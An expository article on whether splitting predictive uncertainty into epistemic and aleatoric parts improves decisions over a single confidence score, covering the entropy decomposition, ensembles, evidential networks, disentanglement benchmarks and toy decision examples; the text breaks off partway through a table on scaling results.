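# Do separate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty estimates improve decisions over a single confidence score?

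## Two kinds of uncertainty and the decisions that depend on them

Researchers in uncertainty quantification, the part of statistics and machine learning that deals with how far to rely on a prediction, usually distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, a die) would remain even if we knew the true distribution of outcomes for a given input. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data or other information could remove it. *Total* uncertainty is the uncertainty of the model's averaged prediction. In the standard treatment, it is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts.

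Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be exactly as unsure about the word as about the coin, but a dictionary can resolve only the uncertainty about the word. The difference matters when somebody has to act on a prediction, because some actions, such as looking things up, ordering another test or asking an expert, only help when the uncertainty comes from ignorance.

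### From a prediction to an action

A typical classifier takes an input and outputs a probability for each possible answer. For a chest X-ray, it might output 0.7 for pneumonia, 0.2 for bronchitis and 0.1 for neither. The simplest confidence score is the highest of these numbers, here 0.7. A decision policy is a rule that turns the available information into an action. One such rule is to report the diagnosis if the score exceeds 0.9 and otherwise call a doctor.

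Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, models a decision with a hidden state $s$ (the disease), an observation $o$ (the X-ray), an action $a$ and a utility $u(s,a)$. The agent sees only $o$, and its available actions may include abstaining or handing the case to a human. If the agent knows the true distribution $p(s|o)$ and cares only about average utility, it needs nothing else. It computes the expected utility of each action under that distribution and takes the best one.

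Real models approximate $p(s|o)$, and calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, makes an approximation usable. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on 30% of those days. Simeone proves that if a predictor's whole distribution is calibrated in this sense, then treating it as the truth is the best policy among all those that use only that distribution.

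This guarantee holds on average over inputs, but not necessarily for any single one. A forecaster who says 30% every day, in a city where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. The most common practical check, the expected calibration error, also uses only the probability of the top class, so a model can pass it while its other probabilities are wrong. And the guarantee covers only policies based on the prediction alone, so a policy that also uses a second number may do better.

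### Splitting the total

To separate the two kinds of uncertainty, a model has to provide more than a single predictive distribution. In general, it needs a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over possible predictive distributions. A crude example is an ensemble of several models trained for the same task. Each model gives its own probabilities, and the spread among them approximates epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that the training data didn't resolve.

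Write $\Theta$ for the unknown true predictive distribution, treated as random, and $Y$ for the outcome. Shannon entropy $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is: 0 bits for a certain outcome, 1 bit for a fair coin. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) states the standard decomposition, which is a classical identity of information theory:

$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid \Theta) + I(Y;\Theta)$$

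The left side is the entropy of the average prediction, which is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual predictions and serves as the aleatoric part. The last term is the mutual information between outcome and hypothesis and serves as the epistemic part. For an ensemble, it is the entropy of the members' average prediction minus the average of the members' own entropies (*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, 2026). The mutual information is large when the hypotheses give very different distributions and zero when they all agree (*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*, 2026). For numerical outcomes there is a variance version, $\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y|\Theta)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y|\Theta])$, where the first term on the right is again the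 aleatoric part.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) derives the choice between entropy and variance from the decision being made. It measures uncertainty as the loss one expects from the action that looks best. This expected loss is the entropy under a logarithmic loss on probabilities, and the variance under squared error. Two people with different loss functions can therefore have good reason to measure the same model's uncertainty differently.

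Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty can distinguish cases that have the same confidence score. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and a trick coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, but nobody has looked. The right forecast for the next flip of either coin is 0.5, so the confidence is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The fair coin has only one hypothesis, whose entropy is 1 bit, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. Each hypothesis about the trick coin predicts the outcome with certainty, so the average entropy is 0 and the whole bit is epistemic. Flipping the trick coin once removes that uncertainty.

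| Coin | Confidence | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two-headed or two-tailed | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown bias, every value equally likely | 0.5 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The coin of unknown bias comes from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, who use it to show that averaging over hypotheses erases the difference between knowing that a coin is fair and knowing nothing about it. The formula labels most of the uncertainty about this coin aleatoric, even though the example is supposed to represent complete ignorance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists this behaviour among the known objections to mutual information. Researchers also dispute whether the estimates from real models separate the two kinds of uncertainty at all.

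### Regret, and inputs unlike the training data

The two kinds of uncertainty correspond to two parts of a model's expected loss. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) divides this loss into irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would suffer, and reducible loss, which is the rest. The reducible loss equals the regret, which is the prediction's expected loss minus that of the best possible prediction for the same input. Under logarithmic loss, forecasting 0.5 for the trick coin gives an expected loss of 1 bit per flip. Somebody who had seen both faces would have no loss, so the regret is 1 bit. For the fair coin, no forecast has a lower expected loss than 0.5, so the regret is zero.

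These numbers match the table, and the match holds under logarithmic loss whenever the second-order distribution correctly describes where the truth may lie. The total uncertainty is then the expected loss of the averaged prediction, the aleatoric part is the expected irreducible loss, and the mutual information is the expected regret. This result depends heavily on that condition. Bickford Smith and colleagues treat these entropies as estimators of the quantities people want, and show that with little data the estimates can be far off even in very simple models.

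The condition is most likely to fail on an out-of-distribution input, one unlike those the model learned from. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of a cactus and returns probabilities of 0.15 and 0.85. The two probabilities must sum to one, so no output can mean "neither". Good calibration on cats and dogs does not make these probabilities reliable, because calibration is an average over a particular population of inputs and the cactus is outside it. An epistemic estimate could in principle flag the picture, provided the hypotheses disagree about it.

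### Where the distinction came from

The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are older than machine learning. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, trace them through Ian Hacking's history of probability, where the first refers to probability as a stable frequency and the second to probability as a degree of belief. Risk analysts then applied the terms to uncertainty in their models. *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment* describes how analysts of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a nuclear-waste repository in the United States, separated the random disruptions that might strike the site over 10,000 years from their own uncertainty about the inputs to their calculations.

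Stephen Hora's 1996 paper on eliciting probabilities from experts became a standard reference, but people draw different lessons from it. Gruber and colleagues cite it to warn that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty often can't be clearly and uniquely separated. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, cites it to argue that separating them carefully is essential when questioning experts and can strongly affect the later analysis. Both seem right, because where to draw the line is partly a choice, and that choice affects the results.

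A serious early doubt about whether decisions need the split came from earthquake engineering. In 1997, a panel of the US National Research Council reviewed a committee's advice that seismic hazard analysts keep the two kinds of uncertainty strictly apart. The panel's chapter, the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, uses the example of a bet on a coin flip. Before the flip, all the uncertainty is aleatory (the engineers' term for aleatoric). After the flip, with the coin still covered, all of it is epistemic, yet a rational bettor should accept the same odds at both moments. The panel also pointed out that a detailed model of individual faults and a simple model of random earthquakes can give about the same average hazard with very different amounts of epistemic uncertainty, so a decision rule that relies on the epistemic part also depends on the analyst's choice of model.

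The panel allowed an exception for cases where the estimated hazard may change during a building's lifetime. Possible revisions should then affect the design today, because strengthening a finished building after an upward revision costs much more than a downward revision saves. On this view, the relevant quantity is how much of the uncertainty later information might resolve, whether that uncertainty is labelled epistemic or aleatoric.

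In *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) define the terms pragmatically, calling uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it. Their most important reason for tracking the distinction is that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on each other. This is why the chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024 for the fair coin and 1 in 2 for the trick coin, although the forecast for any single flip is the same. Ten components whose strength depends on one unknown quantity are like ten flips of the trick coin, so an engineer who treats them as independent will badly underestimate the risk that they fail together.

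In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) observe that engineers still often mix aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In their textbook example, a structure's resistance has mean 50 and standard deviation 10, the load has mean 20 and standard deviation 4, and the failure probability is 0.27%. This calculation treats all four parameters as exact. If they are uncertain, the failure probability is also uncertain, and a single figure doesn't show by how much. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) suggests a practical test from nuclear safety, which is to relabel an uncertainty as the other kind and see whether the study's conclusions change.

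The terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" spread in machine learning after Senge and colleagues applied them to medical decisions in 2014 and Kendall and Gal applied them to computer vision in 2017. According to Gruber and colleagues, epistemic uncertainty once covered several kinds of missing knowledge, including expert judgement, unmeasured variables and the right type of model. But with large neural networks, it came to mean mainly uncertainty about the model's parameters, which more training data would resolve.

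Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on what can be done to reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes overlap on one measured feature but separate cleanly once a second is measured, which removes the aleatoric uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data removes from epistemic uncertainty that only a richer source of data can remove. For example, if a hospital treats no children, adding ten thousand of its own records to a model's training set would do little to reduce the model's uncertainty about children. This distinction is more useful to a decision-maker than the label "epistemic" alone because it shows which action would help.

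### What a second number could be worth

The question is whether knowing the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, in addition to a calibrated confidence score, changes which action is best, and if so, how much better that action is.

For some decisions the answer is plainly no. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that an agent forced to decide at once may have no use for the source of its uncertainty, and the mathematics agrees. In Simeone's Bayesian formula, the expected utility of an action depends on the averaged prediction alone, so two cases with the same averaged prediction call for the same action. The split can matter when the agent may refuse, wait or gather information first. (With more than two classes, a single confidence score also discards part of the averaged prediction. A fair test of the split should check that the improvement doesn't come from simply restoring that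 part.)

With $c$ for the score and $z$ for the split, the value of the extra number is

$$V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a) \mid c, z]\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a) \mid c]\Big]$$

where $u(a)$ is the payoff of action $a$, including any costs. $V$ is never negative for a policy that makes the best use of both numbers, and it is zero whenever the same action is best for every split that occurs at a given score.

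A bag holds equal numbers of fair coins and trick coins. Each trick coin always lands on the same side, which is equally likely to be heads or tails. A player draws one coin, earns 1 for guessing its next flip correctly, and may first pay $k$ to watch a practice flip. Before a practice flip, the player's confidence is 0.5 for every coin. Watching raises the chance of a correct guess to 1 for a trick coin and leaves it at 0.5 for a fair one. If the coins aren't labeled as fair or trick, the player should watch a practice flip only if $k$ is below 0.25. If they are labeled, the player should watch only trick coins, and only if $k$ is below 0.5.

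| Price of watching | Expected payoff without labels | Expected payoff with labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.725 | 0.025 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The labels help most when the price of checking a coin is moderate, because one would check every coin if checking were almost free and none if it were very expensive. The gain also depends on the mix of coins, and if every coin in the bag is a trick coin, the labels don't help at any price. Peale and colleagues report a similar pattern on real and synthetic data. Their method helped when reducible and irreducible uncertainty were not too correlated across inputs.

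A real policy has to rely on estimates instead of the true labels that the player gets in this game. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that these estimates are fundamentally hard to produce because nobody observes samples from the second-order distribution. Ordinary training minimises loss on observed outcomes, so it cannot train a model to predict that distribution faithfully. How accurate the estimates must be depends on the decision. At a price of 0.25, a player who always follows the labels gains from them if they are right more often than chance. At a price of 0.05, following the labels is better than watching every coin only if more than 90% of them are right.

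## How the two estimates are computed and how far they come apart

Researchers have proposed many ways to get a separate epistemic estimate, at very different prices, but most are variants of a few ideas.

### Ensembles and dropout

The standard method, called a deep ensemble, is to train the same network several times from different random starting weights, run each input through all the copies, and apply the entropy decomposition to their outputs. Suppose two copies give pneumonia probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the only alternative is "no pneumonia". Their average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each copy's entropy is 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits for the epistemic estimate. An ensemble of ten takes about ten times as much computation to train and run as a single network.

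Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of the network on each pass. If it stays on at prediction time, repeated passes over the same input give different outputs, which stand in for the outputs of separate ensemble members. This takes less compute to train than an ensemble, but each prediction still requires many passes. The experiments in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026) used 50 per input. Other methods also approximate an ensemble with less compute. A shallow ensemble attaches several output heads to one shared body, and the Laplace approximation fits a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights and samples networks from it.

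All these methods measure disagreement, so they miss a mistake that every member makes. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) show in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* how such a mistake can be mistaken for noise. They drew labels from a known distribution with a curved boundary between two classes and trained networks of different widths on 20,000 examples. Networks with only one or two units per hidden layer couldn't represent the curve, and their predictions were more uncertain than the true distribution. More data would not have removed this excess uncertainty, so it would count as aleatoric under the usual definitions, even though it disappeared in wider networks. The members of an ensemble of small networks would presumably agree with each other, so the ensemble would also count the excess as aleatoric.

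### Predicted noise, evidence and distance

For numerical predictions, a network can estimate the noise directly. It outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each input, and training minimises (up to a constant)

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Predicting a large variance reduces the penalty for errors but raises the first term, so it lowers the total loss only where errors are large. With several dropout passes or ensemble members, the variance version of the decomposition applies, and the average predicted variance is the aleatoric estimate. The extra output adds almost no computation, though the repeated passes take as much as before.

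The weakness is in the loss, which depends on the size of the errors and not on their cause. For a given $\mu$, the variance with the lowest expected loss is

$$\sigma^2 = \mathrm{Var}(Y|x) + (\mu - \mathbb{E}[Y|x])^2$$

If the true noise variance is 1 and the predicted mean is off by 2, the best value of $\sigma^2$ is 5, so four fifths of the estimated noise is model error. Researchers have applied the idea to classification by predicting a mean and variance for each logit, the raw score the network converts into a probability. De Jong and colleagues call this version Gaussian logits.

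Evidential networks need only one pass, in which the network outputs the parameters of a distribution over probability vectors, usually a Dirichlet distribution. With two classes, the parameters are two positive numbers that act like counts of evidence. The outputs (1, 1) and (50, 50) both predict 0.5. But (1, 1) spreads belief evenly over all possible probabilities, as with the coin of unknown bias, and its epistemic estimate is 0.28 bits. For (50, 50), the estimate is only 0.007 bits. The method takes about as much compute as a single network, and both estimates have exact formulas. But because nobody observes distributions over probability vectors, the size of the counts depends heavily on the choice of training loss.

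Distance and density scores leave the predictions as they are. One runs the training data through the network, records the internal features of each example, and fits a cluster to each class. A new input whose features $h$ lie far from every cluster gets a high epistemic score. The Mahalanobis method measures the distance to a cluster with mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$ as

$$\sqrt{(h-m)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-m)}$$

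so a step counts for more in directions in which the training features hardly vary. Scoring takes little more than one pass, though some versions also perturb the input first. The result isn't measured in bits and isn't part of any total, so a policy that wants an aleatoric estimate has to take it from elsewhere, for example from the entropy of the ordinary prediction. The method fails when the network maps an unfamiliar input to familiar features. This can easily happen, because training rewards only those features that help to tell the known classes apart.

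### How strongly the two estimates move together

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplemented nineteen methods and tested them on the image datasets ImageNet (1,000 classes) and CIFAR-10 (ten classes). For the twelve methods that produce a second-order distribution, which the entropy formula can split, they computed the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates. This is 1 if both estimates put the images in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. The other seven methods give a single score that cannot be split, though later papers sometimes attribute the 0.78 to all nineteen.

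At a correlation of 0.99 between the two estimates, the second can hardly change a decision. A correlation of 0.78 leaves about 40% of the variation in one ranking unexplained by the other, and that variation may be useful information or noise.

Some correlation between the estimates is legitimate, because the true components can be correlated. Ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so a model also has less data to learn them from. Mucsányi and colleagues put the unavoidable correlation at 0.45 or less. This figure is rough because it relies partly on the models' own epistemic estimates, but 0.78 is far above it. They also found that the Mahalanobis distance and the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier have a correlation of only 0.15.

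A low correlation alone is weak evidence, since a random number would have an even lower one, but this pair has some further support. Most methods' scores had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with disagreement among human labellers, which was used as the measure of true ambiguity, while the Mahalanobis distance had no correlation with it. The Mahalanobis distance was also best at telling ordinary images from moderately corrupted ones. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers had tuned the method on corruptions of exactly that strength, and its advantage disappeared at the next strength up. DDU, which uses a similar idea, came last on the same task.

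Part of the problem is that the two estimates are never negative and add up to the total, so both must be small whenever the averaged prediction is confident. The total also has the same maximum as each estimate, so an input with the highest possible aleatoric estimate must have an epistemic estimate of zero, however little the model has learned about it.

Small ensembles further restrict which pairs of estimates are possible. With two classes and an averaged prediction of 0.99, two members disagree most when one predicts 1 and the other 0.98, which gives an aleatoric estimate of 0.071 bits and an epistemic estimate of 0.010. With ten members, nine could predict 1 and the tenth 0.9, which raises the epistemic estimate to 0.034 bits. An ensemble needs a hundred members before all 0.081 bits can be epistemic. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* describes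 the unattainable pairs in general. It proposes that they partly explain epistemic collapse, the tendency of epistemic estimates to shrink as models get larger, and finds that larger ensembles reduce the problem.

### Testing each estimate against its own cause

De Jong and colleagues object to using correlation as a test at all. If the true uncertainties rise and fall together in a dataset, two perfect estimates will also be correlated. So they changed one kind of uncertainty at a time. To vary epistemic uncertainty, they trained models on between 1% and 100% of the data. To vary aleatoric uncertainty, they shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels. In each experiment, one estimate should follow the model's error rate and the other should stay put. Their disentanglement error averages the four possible failures:

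$$\tfrac{1}{4}\Big(|\rho(u_a,U_a)-1| + |\rho(u_e,U_e)-1| + |\rho(u_a,U_e)| + |\rho(u_e,U_a)|\Big)$$

Here $u_a$ and $u_e$ are the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, $U_a$ and $U_e$ are the true uncertainties (measured by the error rate in the matching experiment), and $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation.

Perfect separation scores 0. A method that reported an ideal total uncertainty twice would respond fully to both manipulations and score 0.5. Averaged over four small datasets, the entropy decomposition scored between 0.36 and 0.46, depending on the method used to sample the models. Gaussian logits scored between 0.51 and 0.73. So the entropy decomposition partly separates the two uncertainties, but on these datasets it's closer to reporting the total twice than to separating them perfectly.

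The averages hide a large difference between the two estimates. The table gives the four errors for ensembles with the entropy decomposition.

| Error (0 is best) | CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained on ImageNet | ImageNet, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric estimate fails to follow label noise | 0.073 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| Epistemic estimate fails to follow lack of data | 0.042 | 0.266 | 0.026 |
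| Aleatoric estimate follows lack of data | 0.902 | 0.904 | 0.947 |
| Epistemic estimate follows label noise | 0.312 | 0.985 | 0.015 |
| Average | 0.332 | 0.545 | 0.248 |

On ImageNet, the ensemble's epistemic estimate is close to ideal, but its aleatoric estimate responds to a lack of data almost as strongly as to label noise. A policy that uses only the epistemic estimate might therefore do well with this ensemble, even though the two estimates don't properly separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

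The results in the pretrained column are more worrying, because many practitioners start from a pretrained network. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned all three members of the ensemble from the same weights. The epistemic estimates were tiny, and the overall error was worse than that of the method that reports the total twice. This is a single experiment with a small ensemble, but it's plausible that networks disagree less when they start from the same weights. Pretraining may also explain some of the correlation that Mucsányi and colleagues found on ImageNet, where they used a pretrained network. It can't explain their CIFAR-10 result, because they trained those networks from scratch.

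De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that their test evaluates estimates over whole datasets. A policy has to distinguish between individual inputs, and an estimate could respond correctly on average but still rank those inputs badly. Such a policy therefore needs a low disentanglement error, but that may not be enough.

### Building the separation into the model

If the two estimates are correlated because they come from the same predictions, one remedy is to compute them in different parts of the network. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) does this with a concept bottleneck, a model that first predicts human-labelled concepts (such as whether a review is positive about the food) and then derives its final answer from them. The model is credal, meaning it represents each concept by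 a set of probability distributions instead of one.

A fixed language encoder turns the text into features, and separate heads turn the features into a prediction, an epistemic estimate and an aleatoric estimate. The two uncertainty heads share no trainable parameters. The aleatoric head learns to predict the entropy of the human annotations. If three of five annotators label a concept positive and two label it unknown, the target is 0.67 nats (0.97 bits). The epistemic head learns to predict the size of the model's error on the concept.

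Across five text datasets, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for standard methods. The correlation was this low partly because the training objective penalized it. Without the penalty, it was between 0.12 and 0.23 in 24 runs, all on one dataset with one random seed. That is still far below the standard methods, which suggests that the architecture and the separate targets account for much of the reduction.

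The evidence that the aleatoric head measures aleatoric uncertainty is fairly good. On the three datasets with several annotators per item, its estimates correlated with annotator disagreement at 0.68 to 0.74, compared with at most 0.45 for the other methods. The head had the advantage of being trained on such disagreement, which most datasets don't record. On two question-answering datasets, where the measure of ambiguity came from a text corpus, the correlation was 0.42 to 0.45, still higher than for the other methods.

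The evidence for the epistemic head is much weaker, mainly because of its training target. The paper defines epistemic uncertainty as the divergence between the predicted and true distributions. If annotators split 60 to 40 on a concept, a prediction of 0.6 is perfect, so its epistemic uncertainty is zero. But that prediction misses a label of 1 by 0.4 and a label of 0 by 0.6, so the head is trained to output substantial epistemic uncertainty where none exists. Its correlation with actual mistakes was only 0.33 to 0.38, slightly better than the other methods. The paper also reports that a gradient norm in the epistemic pathway fell from 0.687 to 0.646 when the training data quadrupled, and treats this as a sign that more data reduces the estimate, but the drop is only 6% and a gradient norm is not an uncertainty estimate.

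Mukherjee and colleagues also sort 500 questions into four groups and assign an action to each. The table compares their model with semantic entropy, which measures how much a language model's sampled answers differ in meaning.

| Epistemic / aleatoric | Proposed action | Semantic entropy: accuracy (questions) | Separated model: accuracy (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low / low | Accept | 78% (198) | 76% (119) |
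| High / low | Collect data | 61% (52) | 66% (136) |
| Low / high | Human review | 79% (53) | 83% (127) |
| High / high | Abstain | 55% (197) | 60% (118) |

Any two uncorrelated scores would be expected to produce even groups, whatever they measure, so the even group sizes do not by themselves support the paper's claim that the separation is useful for decisions. The order of the accuracies is the same for both methods, so the main change is in how many questions land in each group. The questions proposed for human review are the ones the model already answers best, so reviewing them is an inefficient way to catch errors. Nobody carried out the four actions and compared the results, so whether the separation improves decisions is untested here.

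One of their results is relevant to decisions. On the same type of question, they measured how well each method's uncertainty score separated right answers from wrong ones. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 is guessing). When questions were highly ambiguous, the standard methods fell to between 0.51 and 0.53, while the separated model still reached 0.65. Extra supervision on ambiguity may therefore help find errors when ordinary scores are barely better than guessing.

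### Whether two terms are enough

The problems with the estimates may start with the definitions. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (2025) argues that popular definitions of the two terms contradict each other. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves one such conflict. Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the mutual information and also describe it as the part that vanishes with more training data, but no way of dividing uncertainty into the two types can satisfy both definitions in every case. The definitions conflict when only a richer source of data would help. In the example of the hospital that treats no children, the mutual information stays high no matter how many ordinary records are added.

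*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025 conference version) argues more broadly that researchers want at least four quantities but have only two words for them. The four are the model's uncertainty about the next outcome, the expected fall in that uncertainty after new data, how well the model actually predicts, and how spread out the real data are. A confident model can be wrong, so no measure computed only from the model's own probabilities can establish that it predicts well. *Position* (2026) adds uncertainty about the domain, meaning whether the input comes from the kind of data the model learned from. A distribution over labels for a given input doesn't contain this information, so the paper argues that models should represent the joint distribution of inputs and labels.

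The expected fall in uncertainty is the most useful of these quantities for decisions. Bickford Smith and colleagues define it relative to a plan for acquiring data and a rule for updating the model, so it has different values for ordering a blood test and for collecting another thousand X-rays. A single epistemic score can't represent this difference. But somebody has to specify the plan and simulate its results, which is much harder than measuring the disagreement in an ensemble.

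Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier defend the distinction in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning* (2026). According to Alamri and colleagues, Sale et al. argue that the distinction is always relative to a stated modelling setup, including which features and models are available. On this view, its alleged failures are "better understood as flaws of particular mathematical frameworks".

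This seems a good defence of the concept, and it's consistent with the cases in which the mutual information goes wrong, but it doesn't help a policy whose only input is the mutual information. The two sides also disagree less than the titles suggest. Once the setup includes the decision-maker's possible actions, both would ask how much of the uncertainty those actions could remove. Alamri and colleagues take much the same position when they say "reducible" is incomplete until one names the resource, such as more data, a larger model or more computation.

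### Fitting the measure to the task

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) accept the terms aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty but argue that no single formula suits every use. They define total uncertainty as expected loss, aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible loss, and epistemic uncertainty as regret, and they choose the loss function to suit the task. With logarithmic loss, these definitions produce the entropy decomposition.

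Under zero-one loss, which counts each wrong answer as 1 and each right answer as 0, the total uncertainty is one minus the highest averaged class probability, so it carries the same information as the ordinary confidence score. The epistemic part is the expected gain in accuracy from learning which class is really the most likely. If two ensemble members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to the same class, both predict that class, so this epistemic measure is zero. The mutual information is still 0.09 bits, because the two probabilities differ.

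The paper proves that a model allowed to abstain does best by rejecting the inputs with the highest expected loss, so inputs should be ranked by their total uncertainty under the task's loss. If the aim is to avoid wrong answers, the confidence score already gives this ranking, and splitting the score can make the ranking worse but not better. This assumes that the averaged prediction is accurate.

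Other measures work better for other tasks. Of the three epistemic measures compared, mutual information was the best at detecting unfamiliar images. When an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 had to detect images from the related CIFAR-100 collection, mutual information reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.85 for the squared-error version and 0.76 for the zero-one version. For choosing which examples to label next, the model learned fastest with the zero-one version, presumably because that version doesn't count disagreements that wouldn't change the answer.

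*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark from an overlapping team, supports some of this and complicates the rest. It introduces a software package of the same name and uses it to compare methods on the same three tasks. For abstaining on ImageNet, a single ordinary network was highly competitive, and evidential networks did consistently worse. The methods that beat the single network differed in how they represented uncertainty, which suggests that the quality of the underlying ensemble mattered more than the choice of formula. For detecting unfamiliar images, ensembles were clearly better than the single network, and evidential networks were again among the worst.

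When used to choose which examples to label, total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty on CIFAR-10 and consistently better on two tabular datasets. This is surprising because epistemic uncertainty should have had its clearest advantage in this task. On the tabular data, no method beat labeling the examples for which an ordinary network gave its top two classes the closest scores. These results don't directly contradict the earlier paper, whose main experiment compared epistemic measures only with each other. *probly* suggests that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundary between classes, where a new label is informative, and leaves open whether better epistemic estimates would change the result.

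In their CIFAR-10 experiment, ensembles clearly outperformed the single network, but an ensemble that picked its examples at random already matched the single network using its best selection rule. Most of the advantage therefore came from the ensembles' better predictions. Comparing an ensemble's epistemic estimate with a single network's confidence score mixes the effect of better predictions with the effect of the uncertainty estimate. A fair comparison would compute the confidence score from the same ensemble.

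## How data size, label noise and unfamiliar inputs change the balance

A coin of unknown bias shows how the balance between the two kinds of uncertainty shifts as data arrive. Suppose every probability of heads is equally likely at first, and $n$ flips then give $h$ heads. By Bayes' rule, the forecast for the next flip is $m = (h+1)/(n+2)$, and the variance version of the decomposition becomes

$$\underbrace{m(1-m)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{n+2}{n+3}\,m(1-m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n+3}\,m(1-m)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

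With equal numbers of heads and tails, the forecast never moves, but the epistemic part almost disappears.

| Flips so far | Forecast | Total variance | Epistemic part | Epistemic share | Forecast after one more head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 33% | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 20% | 0.600 |
| 98 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 1% | 0.505 |

The confidence score is 0.5 in every row, so it can't show that one more flip would change the forecast a lot in the first row and hardly at all in the last.

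One score is enough when every coin has been flipped the same number of times. By the same formula, the epistemic share is then $1/(n+3)$ for every coin, whatever the results, so the forecast alone determines both the epistemic and the aleatoric uncertainty. A second number adds information only if the amount of relevant data differs from case to case, which is common in practice because a training set usually contains many examples of some kinds of input and few of others.

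### More data

For the coin, epistemic uncertainty falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) note that Bayesian models have this rate if the data can in principle determine their parameters, but that it isn't guaranteed for networks with more parameters than the data can determine. In their vision and language experiments, the uncertainty estimates followed power laws in dataset size. They conclude that even very large datasets typically leave enough epistemic uncertainty to matter.

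Estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be wrong, but Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, built a dataset for which they could calculate the true values. They trained three normalizing flows, one each on photos of cats, dogs and wild animals, and drew new images from them. A normalizing flow is a generative model that gives every image an exact probability density, so Bayes' rule gives the exact class probabilities for each new image. The irreducible, or aleatoric, loss was 0.012 nats, and any loss a classifier had above that was epistemic.

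| Training images | ResNet-18: epistemic loss (share of total) | Vision transformer: epistemic loss (share of total) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.160 (93%) | 0.131 (92%) |
| 5,000 | 0.058 (83%) | 0.099 (89%) |
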